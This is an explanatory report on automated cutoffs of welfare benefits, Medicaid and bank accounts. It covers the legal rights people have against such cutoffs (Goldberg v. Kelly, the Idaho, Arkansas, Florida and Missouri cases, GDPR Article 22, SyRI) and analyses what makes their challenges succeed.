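At first, California paid too many false claims. A temporary federal programme for people outside regular unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed, began without the state programme's basic fraud safeguards. Most states checked claims against prison records, but California did not, according to CalMatters (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) reported a state audit's finding that the Employment Development Department (EDD) had failed to act on fraud warnings for months.

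State officials estimated that about $20 billion of the $181 billion paid out was fraudulent. Of this, $18.7 billion came from the temporary federal programmes and $1.3 billion from regular state benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers the state figure too high because EDD counted a state claim as fraudulent if the worker did not respond to a request to confirm their identity. The true state figure could be as low as $100 million.

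EDD then overcorrected. In December 2020 it hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud, and it stopped payment without warning on all 1.1 million that the consultant flagged. An earlier report by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) put the number at 1.4 million. These suspensions were separate from Bank of America's account freezes in the same months. About 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate, so at most 45% of those flagged were fraudulent. The legitimate claimants went several weeks without benefits.

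### How to compare the two errors

A simple formula puts both errors on the same scale:

net value = (correct stops × money saved per stop) − (wrongful stops × harm per person) − running costs

Suppose all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and stopping each one saved $5,000. The suspensions would then have saved $2.5 billion. If we ignore running costs, they would have been worthwhile if the average harm to the 600,000 legitimate claimants was below about $4,170.

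But this compares the suspensions with doing nothing. The Legislative Analyst's Office proposed a better alternative, that EDD warn people and give them 30 days to prove their identity before stopping payment. Compared with that, immediate suspension saves only the fraudulent payments that would be made during the notice period. The table assumes four weeks' notice, payments of $300 a week, and that every flagged claim was still being paid. It also allows for legitimate claimants among those who never confirmed their identity.

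| Fraudulent claims | Legitimate claims | Saved by suspending immediately | Harm per legitimate claimant at which the savings are cancelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 600,000 | $600 million | $1,000 |
| 300,000 | 800,000 | $360 million | $450 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $120 million | $120 |

Even under the assumptions most favourable to EDD, immediate suspension was better only if four weeks without income did a typical unemployed person less than $1,000 of harm. A warning might have given criminals time to move money, which would raise these thresholds. Still, the case for giving notice looks strong, especially if many legitimate claimants gave up.

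Preventing some wrong payments can also matter more than preventing others. An overpayment to a family slightly above the income limit at least helps that family, while a payment to a foreign crime ring helps nobody the programme is meant for. An agency might therefore reasonably accept more wrongful stops to prevent organised theft than to catch small mistakes in reported earnings.

### Why agencies mostly count savings

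When an agency correctly stops a payment, it can record the money saved in its annual accounts. It usually learns of a wrongful stop only if the person challenges it, and it may even mistake someone who gives up for a successful detection. HMRC's savings forecast for its child benefit checks, for instance, did not put a monetary value on the harm to entitled families. Landlords, relatives and hospitals bear much of that harm, so it never appears in the agency's budget.

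Funding arrangements reinforce this. California employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax that rises when their former workers claim benefits, and the federal government presses the state to avoid overpayments. CHBRP's *Timeline of H.R.1 and State Budget Impacts on Medi-Cal* (2026) reports that, from the 2030 fiscal year, states with erroneous excess Medicaid payments above 3% will have to repay some federal money. It lists no matching penalty for dropping eligible people.

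Definitions can also hide wrongful stops. California's legislature ordered EDD to report how many workers it had found ineligible. EDD reported 705,000 denials and disqualifications up to June 2021, but left out 3.4 million procedural ones because it interpreted "found ineligible" to exclude them. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that improper denials in the regular programme leave between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits unpaid each year. If that estimate is right, the amount the state wrongly withholds in a typical year is at least several times the lowest estimate of the programme's fraud losses during the whole pandemic.

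### What is known about harm per wrongful stop

The best-documented harm is the time people go without help. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* reports that 90,348 people, 13% of the enrollees studied, lost Medicaid at their renewal deadline. More than half were still without it a year later. When someone returns, processing the loss and the new enrolment costs Medicaid up to $500, so wrongly ending someone's coverage can also cost the programme money.

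Losing Medicaid does not always leave a person uninsured. In the first year after the pandemic protections ended, the median state terminated coverage for 26.6% of its earlier enrolment, yet the share of people without any insurance rose only modestly, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Many people re-enrolled or found other cover. Counting every termination as a year without insurance would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

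Less is known about the harm from losing cash benefits. Michigan's false fraud findings led to foreclosures and bankruptcies, but nobody has established how common these were. Compensation is only a rough measure of the harm, because the amounts in the child benefit, Wells Fargo and Robodebt cases also depended on what claimants could prove or what the parties agreed to.

A few people probably suffer most of the harm, which makes the average hard to estimate. If 95 out of 100 people wrongly cut off pay $100 in late fees and the other five are evicted and lose $10,000 each, the average harm is $595, almost six times what a typical person loses. A small survey could easily miss the evictions. Wu and Meyer suggest using their Indiana data to study what happened to people's finances and health after they lost aid. Agencies could also follow up a large random sample of the people they cut off,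 first establishing who was entitled and then asking about rent arrears, debts and missed medical treatment.

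## What legal rights does a person have against an automated cutoff?

A person's rights depend mostly on who cut off the money. An American state that ends someone's health coverage must warn them, give its reasons and, if they appeal quickly enough, usually continue the coverage until it has heard the appeal. A bank may need little more than a clause in its contract to close an account. European law adds rights concerning automated decisions that bind both agencies and banks, but the main one applies only if no human really made the decision.

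### A hearing before the money stops

When a group of New York City residents sued over lost welfare payments in the late 1960s, no rule required officials to warn anyone before stopping the money. The city then began requiring caseworkers to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. The recipient got a letter giving reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. They could get a full hearing only after payments had stopped, and they received back pay if they won.

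The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. People who qualify for welfare are legally entitled to it, so the state cannot take it away without the fair procedure, or "due process", that the Constitution requires. The court's main concern was how recipients would live while they disputed the decision. A contractor who loses government work can usually live on something else in the meantime. A welfare recipient may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent leaves him less able to fight the decision. Repaying the missed benefits later does not solve that problem. New York also conceded that it was missing its own deadlines for hearings.

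Before ending payments, the state therefore had to give the recipient notice with detailed reasons, then let him speak in person to an impartial official and question the witnesses against him. He could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to supply one. The loss of an entitlement triggers these rights, however the agency came to suspect the person, so a ruling about caseworkers and paper files still applies to cutoffs made by software.

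The Supreme Court limited the *Goldberg* principle six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much the risk of error would fall with more procedure, and the burden that procedure would place on the government. Under this test, the court let the government stop disability insurance payments before a hearing, partly because that benefit does not depend on financial need. *Goldberg* is therefore strongest for benefits that only poor people receive.

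The right to keep receiving benefits during an appeal now comes mainly from statutes and regulations. Under the Medicaid rules, a state must normally give ten days' notice of a cut, and it may not make the cut before the hearing if the person appeals in time. For example, if a notice dated 1 March announces a cut on 11 March, someone who appeals on 9 March keeps her care until the decision. If she appeals on 20 March, she still gets a hearing but may have to manage without care until then. The state can also try to recover the cost of continued care from people who lose, which must deter some who would have won. Congress later let many disability insurance recipients choose to keep their benefits during an appeal, although the Constitution did not require it.

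### Idaho: a formula the state could not defend

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor visits each of the roughly 3,600 participants and fills out a checkbox form, and software converts the answers into a yearly budget. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, shows part of the calculation for one woman. The software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before other adjustments.

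The participants could check that sum, but not why her age reduced it by $3,190.68. Their lawsuit alleged that the state had cut benefits by up to 40% and refused to disclose the formula, which the state called a trade secret, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

The formula rested on very poor data. The state had started with 3,512 participant records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them, about 21%. Staff had discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and others had ID numbers that matched nobody or impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million. The state replied that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. The judge thought that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. The state's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

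State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished reconsideration by hand, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The people who asked for reconsideration probably had the worst budgets, but the rate still suggests that staff were correcting a lot of mistakes.

The appeal that remained was a poor substitute. Participants had to show that they needed more money for "health and safety", a phrase no regulation defined. A hearing officer could send a case back but not change a budget. Participants could not use the completed assessment booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted the contents kept confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

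The court had already blocked the cuts because the notices did not explain them. In 2016 it also ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. This ruling applied due process to the calculation itself, whereas *Goldberg* had concerned the procedure around a decision. The judge ordered the state to define its standard, give reasons when it rejected a challenge, allow the booklet into hearings and ensure that every appellant had a competent helper. The state also had to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

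No new formula has replaced it. Idaho promised one in a settlement approved in January 2017. It later chose a commercial assessment tool, but the tool's publisher refused to let participants see the user manual. In August 2023 a court ruled that budgets could not rest on a secret manual, and the publisher stopped working with the state, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the department in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline, but accepted that it had made serious efforts. In January 2026 the department wrote that it had gone "back to square one", as quoted in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

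Participants have meanwhile kept the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This matters a great deal to someone who needs help with eating and washing, but it only suspends the formula's cuts, and people still have no budget system they can check.

### Arkansas: one formula after another

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or frail elderly person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide instead, and almost half the people in the programme lost services, according to Chief Judge Smith in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, said that most recipients' care fell from about eight hours a day to about five, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

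Claimants challenged Arkansas's formula in federal and state court on different grounds. In November 2016, a federal court found the notices deficient and ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health. In the state courts, claimants argued that Arkansas had adopted the formula without properly telling the public what it was. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* summarises a 2017 ruling in which the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour and held that they did not have to go through the agency's appeals first.

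In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the formula for any beneficiary until it had adopted the formula properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. This kind of right can help people who never complained, because it depends on a defect in how the agency made the rule, and one successful case removes the rule for everyone. But the agency can fix the defect by repeating the process with better paperwork. Arkansas started to do that, and a panel of legislators let the formula through in September 2018 despite complaints from disabled people.

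The state could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion either. The federal Medicaid agency had told the state in June that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In January 2019 the state switched to a different tool, in which a contractor's nurses ask the questions and another algorithm sorts people into tiers.

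The three claimants in *Elder v. Gillespie* lost some or all of their care under the new tool. Each asked to keep their care during an appeal, as the rules allow, but Arkansas cut it anyway. Two of them went without services for about three months and the third for about two. The state admitted this but called it a mistake. The claimants alleged that the state's computers were programmed to make every cut by the tenth day after the notice, even if the person had appealed, and that the same thing had happened to at least 30 other people until a lawyer intervened. These claims remain allegations because the appeals court decided only that the case could go ahead.

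If these claims are true, payments ended despite the legal right simply because nobody had connected the appeals office to the program that ended them. The Arkansas Department of Human Services has since proposed to continue benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out, which would remove one of the steps that can fail.

### Florida: what a notice has to contain

A right to notice does little good if people cannot understand the notice. In January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled that Florida's notices ending Medicaid coverage were unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026). She wrote that the notices "border on the incomprehensible", according to *Case Explainer* (2026) by the claimants' lawyers Avery, DeBriere and colleagues.

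Florida had argued that the public is presumed to know the law and that anyone confused could contact the call centre or a local office, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), another account from the claimants' side. The call centre blocked 54% of the calls it received. One mother who did get through heard that she earned too much, although she had just had a baby and both of them were entitled to coverage whatever her income. Judge Howard held that the state could not make people go and find an adequate notice for themselves. (A Missouri ruling that Daw and colleagues discuss treated an overloaded phone line as a due process violation in its own right.)

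When Florida ends someone's coverage because of income, it must now state whom the decision affects, the household size and income it used, the category of coverage, and the income limit it applied. These details let a family catch the most common kind of mistake. Another mother, who had seven children, needed a lawyer to work out that the state had probably failed to count everyone in her household. She could have seen that herself if the notice had stated the household size.

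A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Florida's decision can still be wrong even when the notice is clear, and the family then has to appeal.

People in other states may not get that far in federal court. States are largely immune from federal lawsuits over past wrongs, though a judge can order officials to stop a continuing violation. When a Nebraska woman sued over the notice that had ended her Medicaid, an appeals court treated the termination as a completed event and dismissed the case in August 2025, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*. The same appeals court had let the Arkansas case proceed because the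 state would reassess those claimants every year under the same system. Oddly, a person whose benefits the state has ended for good can therefore find it harder to sue than one who still faces another cut.

### Europe: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

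An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have been unable to explain the score to the woman, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so.

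The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always stop payment when a risk score is high. But someone would have to prove that the staff do this, and the office holds the records.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data had been used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This right would have helped Idaho's participants, but it covers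 only information and does not entitle a refused customer to a contract.

The European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025. The rewrite would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A separate amendment to the AI Act, which took effect in July 2026, left Article 22 unchanged.

The AI Act puts duties on those who build and use a system, and these duties apply whether or not anyone complains. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, or when lenders use it to judge creditworthiness. Such systems will need risk controls, suitable data, logs and effective human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even if a human signed off on it. But the July amendment postponed the high-risk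 duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act will still have two gaps after that. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging or the logic trees in MiDAS. Its credit category also excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, the kind of software most likely to freeze an account.

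### The human rights route

A Dutch case shows that claimants can win without proving that any decision was automated. SyRI was a government system that combined records from up to 17 broad categories of data to list people worth investigating for fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, which Parliament had passed without debate, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

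According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the court accepted that fighting benefit fraud with new technology was legitimate, but objected that outsiders could not check the balance the government had struck. The risk model was secret, people did not learn that the system had flagged them, and the system could use almost any personal data. The government had also used the system only in poor neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination.

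An intrusion on privacy is enough to trigger this right, so campaign groups could sue without waiting for someone to lose money. Winning such a case removes the law but does not compensate anyone. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the ruling's immediate effects limited because it came from a court of first instance and concerned one badly drafted law, which a government could replace with a narrower, more transparent one. The court declined to decide whether SyRI fell under Article 22, but found that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned even before any investigation.

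South Africa's constitution goes further by including a right of access to social assistance. In January 2025 the High Court used that right to strike down rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. People could apply and appeal only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. A deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or belonged to someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

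The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. That year's rules also lowered the income limit, so the automated checks may not explain the whole fall. Unlike *Goldberg*, which protected people already on welfare, this ruling helps applicants whom the software rejected when they first applied. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026. An appeal normally suspends such an order in South Africa, so the ruling alone did not force the government to drop the checks.

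### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. With some exceptions, the old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects. The new rule generally permits them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims.

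The woman who holds £12,000 in trust for her brother could insist that an official look at her case if software alone had suspended her payments. But if a caseworker had opened her file for 20 seconds and clicked "suspend", she would first have to argue that this was not meaningful human involvement, and she would not know how long the caseworker had spent on it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

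The new rights also do not keep payments going during a dispute. British law does that only in some cases. For example, someone who appeals against a finding that she is fit for work can often receive Employment and Support Allowance at a basic rate until the tribunal decides.

### What a bank owes its customer

The US Constitution restrains governments, so a private bank generally owes nobody a *Goldberg* hearing. American account agreements typically let the bank close an account whenever it likes, and many send disputes to private arbitration. No federal law gives people a right to an account. The EU and the UK do provide one, in a basic form, and regulate how banks close accounts. The main protections beyond the contract are narrow:

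| Right | What triggers it | What it gives | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening report (US) | A bank refuses an account because of a report from an outside company | The company's name, a free copy and a way to dispute errors | The bank relied on its own records |
| Notice of closure (UK) | The bank ends an ongoing account contract | 90 days and specific reasons for accounts opened since late April 2026, and usually two months for older ones | Exceptions for suspected crime |
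| Basic account (EU and UK) | A legal resident has no other suitable account in the country | An account for wages, benefits and everyday payments | Opening it would breach money-laundering rules, or the customer used it for crime |
| Ombudsman (UK) | The bank rejects a complaint or, in most cases, fails to answer within eight weeks | A free decision that binds the bank if the customer accepts it | The account can stay closed in the meantime |

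The ombudsman may be the most useful of these for someone wrongly suspected. It can accept evidence from the bank in confidence, so it can judge reasons the customer is not allowed to see, including some covered by the secrecy of suspicious activity reports. The customer still has to argue her case without knowing what the evidence is.

A customer can sue a bank for the money it cost her if her contract allows her to go to court, while immunity often blocks a similar claim against an American state. But a bank's duties mostly concern how it ends the relationship. It does not have to find out whether the customer will be able to buy food next week, which was the deciding fact in *Goldberg*.

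Many people rely on a single bank account to receive their benefits. Even if the state follows every rule on continuing payments during an appeal, a claimant will still have nothing to live on if her bank has frozen that account.

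## What makes a challenge succeed or fail in practice?

A person whose benefit is stopped by mistake has to complete five steps before a legal right helps her. She has to learn of the cutoff, get evidence, find someone with the power to overrule the decision, meet whatever standard that person applies, and then get the agency to correct the error. No single step looks very hard, but if 80% of the people who reach each step complete it (an invented figure), only about 33% get a correction.

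People in the earlier cases got stuck at different steps. In Idaho, for example, they could not get evidence about a secret formula, while British claimants have nowhere to appeal a suspension.

### Evidence and outcomes in 168 cases

Stewart tried to measure how much the second step matters. He searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys and journalism for formal challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. He kept 168, of which 30 fall in his category for government benefits. He identifies five types of failure: the person gets no reason, gets a reason she cannot check, has evidence but nowhere to submit it, faces a reviewer with no clear criteria, or wins but sees nothing change.

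He then coded each case by what the challengers obtained. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs, or patterns that revealed something about the system. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

Challengers with some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without any succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. Some challengers lost despite having evidence, and six of the losses were claims against online platforms, which a US law shields from liability for much of what users post.

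Stewart says these figures do not show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge both to order disclosure and to rule for the claimant. Claimants with and without evidence also had different resources. Government agencies, many of which can demand documents, had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while most of the cases without evidence were brought by people with private lawyers or none.

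The coding is another weakness. Stewart did it alone and recoded 50 cases two weeks later, which tests his consistency but not whether anyone else would agree. In borderline cases, he coded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claim stayed general. Someone with a weak case could easily be coded as having no access, whatever documents she had seen.

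His counts are also inconsistent. The main table has 11 resolved cases without evidence, another has 13, and the appendix lists 14. The gap between 11 and 14 seems to come from disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the text describes as losses with evidence and the appendix lists as losses without it. The contrast remains, since 1 in 14 is still only 7%, but it is based on very few cases.

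For benefits, the answer rests on three cases. Challenges failed in Indiana, over welfare automation, and in India, where the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar identity system. In California, public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed the mass suspension of unemployment claims. It is hard to tell from these cases what difference more evidence would have made.

Several other entries fit badly with the records described in earlier sections. Stewart codes the Dutch SyRI case as full access, although the risk model stayed secret. *Indiana v. IBM* was a dispute between a state and its contractor, so the winner was not someone who had lost benefits. The database includes a 2023 action against Bank of America over fees and withheld rewards, but omits the actions over frozen accounts at that bank and at Wells Fargo. Evidence very probably helps claimants, but 93% is not a reliable estimate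 of their chance of winning once they have it.

### Letting people test the decision

Stewart proposes a remedy he calls counterfactual interrogation, a right to test a decision by changing the inputs. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case to the same version of the model. She would see the score for each but not the model's internals.

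Suppose a benefits office investigates anyone who scores above 0.56, and a woman with four past addresses scores 0.60. If she recalculates the score with one address instead of four, it falls to 0.49. She then has evidence that her moves put her over the threshold, and the office would have to justify counting them against her. Under Stewart's proposal, a change that moves the score across the threshold, or by more than 15 percentile points, would be grounds for appeal but would not automatically reverse the decision.

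This would improve on being told "0.73" and would not require a lawsuit. It would help less with a fixed rule. The woman holding £12,000 in trust for her brother could enter £5,000 and see the flag disappear, but she would still have to prove that the money was his.

Criminals could use the tests to learn how to avoid detection. Stewart thinks 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model, but he would still let only licensed representatives or regulators test fraud-detection models. That restriction would cover many of the benefit checks and account freezes described so far. His three tiers of access don't mention government benefits. An organisation could also make its model behave better in tests than in real use, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits.

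### How institutions push back

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) follows 43 disputes over time instead of coding each as won or lost. It identifies four kinds of challengers: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators. It also describes six ways institutions can respond: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who can bring a challenge and where, defending the software as the better choice, keeping information secret, and making small concessions while delaying larger ones.

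One institution can use several of these defenses. Arkansas pointed to people whose care hours had risen and called its algorithm more objective than nurses. It also argued that claimants had to finish the agency's own appeals first, and it made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting a wider audit. Even when such arguments fail, as the one about appeals did, answering them takes time that a person without care or income may not have.

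Challenges succeeded fastest where the harm was immediate, its cause was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt. Britain dropped its algorithm for school exam grades within days of the results in 2020 because it could use teachers' assessments instead. Benefit agencies often have no substitute ready, and a court that strikes down a formula doesn't provide a replacement.

Wins are often partial, in part because an institution can delay or narrow the changes it has promised. Pi and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as a separate stage. They class the Idaho case as minimal or unresolved because the state has still not delivered the formula it promised. Stewart counts it as a success, but both labels are defensible, since participants have at least kept their budgets. A system that one institution abandons can also return elsewhere.

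Only a few of the 43 cases concern benefits; others involve chatbots, deepfakes and data centres. Pi and colleagues stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns. That is a sensible way to list tactics, but it can't show how common each one is.

### Missouri: denied for not getting through

Missouri's software automatically denied food aid to anyone who had not completed the required interview within 30 days, however often they had called. People lost aid because the interview had not happened, not because a formula misjudged their eligibility. Almost 60,000 applications and renewals were denied this way in 2023, according to *Holmes v. Knodell* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2024).

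The phone system also ended some calls automatically. When the queue exceeded a set length, the system added two hours to a caller's estimated wait and ended the call if that total ran past closing time. Someone who rang at 2 p.m. with an estimated wait of two hours and five minutes would be cut off, although staff might have reached her almost two hours before the lines closed at 6 p.m. Callers could book an appointment by phone only once they were in the queue, so the people the system turned away could not book one that way.

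Mary Holmes, a SNAP applicant in Missouri, called the state at least 11 times in a month without reaching anyone. Once, the state's automatic dialler called her and placed her at number 692 in the queue, where she waited four hours, according to *Missouri judge denies state's request to dismiss federal SNAP lawsuit* by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), which helped bring her case. The state denied her application in February 2022. After she sued, she got an interview and then her benefits. The state argued that this made the lawsuit pointless, but the judge let it continue.

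In May 2024 he ruled for the claimants. He also ordered monthly figures on applications and waiting times, which the department had to send to several members of the state government too, KCUR (2024) reported. The figures gave him little reason for patience. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), he found no progress. In March 2025 the interview line had turned away 50,488 calls, and 48% of applications had failed solely for lack of an interview. (That may mean 48% of denials, since his earlier ruling described a similar figure both ways.)

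The state did not dispute that the claimants' proposals would improve the service, but said it lacked the resources. The judge ordered it to keep waits under 20 minutes for 90% of callers and to reduce rejections for missed interviews to 20% of applications. He also barred it from denying applicants who had made reasonable attempts to get through.

The state appealed. In August 2026, the appeals court upheld part of the ruling in *Holmes v. Bax*, reversed part of it, and threw out the order, including its limits on waiting times (Judge Shepherd, 2026). The case went back to the trial court more than four years after Holmes had sued.

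### A queue that feeds itself

Missouri had estimated that it needed about 400 people working only on interviews to answer most calls within two minutes. It had 200 to 300, who also did other work. Daw and colleagues built a model of the phone lines to find out what hiring more people would achieve and what else might work.

Erlang-A, the standard model for staffing a call centre, assumes that callers who hang up don't call back, so hang-ups shorten the queue. This may be realistic for a shop, but people who need food usually call again.

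A modest increase in capacity can relieve a phone line that looks overwhelmed, because many of the calls are repeats. Suppose 1,000 new people call each day, staff can answer 800 calls, and three-quarters of those who hang up try again. The line settles at 1,600 calls a day, including 600 repeats. Half end in a hang-up, and 200 people a day give up for good. If staff could answer 900 calls, the total would fall to 1,300 and hang-ups would fall from 800 to 400.

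The full model lets people call back within hours or after several days. Some who do reach an interviewer have to call again because a document is missing, and those who succeed return months later to renew. In an overloaded centre, the number who give up each day is

people lost = new callers − (successful calls × share of those calls that go to new callers)

Staff can reduce the losses by answering more calls or by resolving more of them the first time. Less frequent renewals also help, because they leave more of the successful calls for new applicants.

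Daw and colleagues used daily reports on four call centres, which the lawsuit had uncovered. The reports recorded staffing, call volumes, call lengths and waiting times, but not which callers were redialling. The researchers therefore tried a range of plausible rates for giving up and redialling, and chose the number of new callers that best reproduced the observed waits. At one centre that received about 2,930 calls a day, they estimated that only about 620 came from new applicants.

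That centre had 52 staff. To bring its average wait below a minute, it would need 194 according to the model, or 125 according to Erlang-A. The study's largest gap between the two models, about 85%, is less convincing because the model assumes overload, and the centre behind that figure does not appear overloaded. Callers there waited about four minutes, but on the published figures, staff could have handled about 840 calls a day and received 228.

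Daw and colleagues use data from the busy centre to estimate that Missouri could meet its two-minute goal without hiring anyone if it cut the length of calls by 75% or renewed benefits yearly instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. Missouri may already have some of the gain from yearly renewal, because Shepherd describes it as typical there. The model also can't predict whether a particular caller will get through within 30 days, which decides her case.

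### Why appeal success rates mislead

Few people challenge decisions even when they can. Stewart cites about 8 million credit-report disputes a year among 200 million Americans with credit records, or 4%. Stewart also cites two to five requests per 1,000 people to see their own data under European law. Most people in both groups had nothing to dispute, so these rates are weak evidence of how often people who have lost money challenge the decision.

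California's unemployment agency provides a better figure. Claimants appealed against roughly 6% of its pandemic disqualifications and won 78% of those appeals. It's tempting to conclude that 78% of all the disqualifications were wrong, but people who appeal differ from those who don't. Two invented groups of 1,000 people show how little the appeals reveal:

| | Mostly correct cutoffs | Mostly wrong cutoffs |
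|---|---|---|
| People wrongly cut off | 300 | 800 |
| Wrongly cut off who appeal | 45 (15%) | 45 (5.6%) |
| Rightly cut off who appeal | 14 (2%) | 14 (7%) |
| Share of all who appeal | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Appeals that succeed | 76% | 76% |

The first column applies if people mostly appeal when they know they are right. The second could arise if people who are wrongly cut off often can't manage the appeal process, such as those who couldn't get through on the phone in the first place. An agency that looks only at its appeals can't tell which situation it is in.

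Michigan is a rare case with figures for both appealed and unappealed fraud findings. Judges fully upheld only 8% of the findings that reached them, and the state's unemployment agency later reversed 70% of the unappealed ones. The judges and the agency may have applied different standards, but most of the people who never appealed had also been wrongly accused. The administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Daw and colleagues cite, argues that agencies should monitor their own accuracy because appeals reveal only a small fraction of their errors.

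### Who brings the cases that change systems

Individuals supply the facts for a challenge and, in American federal courts, usually the right to sue, but they rarely change a system alone. An agency can settle one person's complaint cheaply without changing the system. All three individuals in the Missouri case got interviews after joining it, but this didn't help other people who were still waiting.

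Their case lasted because lawyers kept it going. NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* quotes lawyers from a local legal aid organisation and from Stinson, a commercial law firm. Legal aid offices are well placed to notice a faulty system because they see many clients with the same problem. In Stewart's data, too, government agencies, public-interest groups, unions or academics backed roughly three-quarters of the resolved cases.

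Campaign groups can publicise a problem and pay for research, but some courts will not let them sue. Empower Missouri, a co-claimant in the Missouri case, had spent $96,000 responding to the state's failures. Shepherd ruled that the spending gave it no right to sue, because an organisation can't create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy. A group that directly helped applicants with interviews might have had a stronger claim if the phone system had obstructed that work. Dutch courts were more open to campaigners in the SyRI case.

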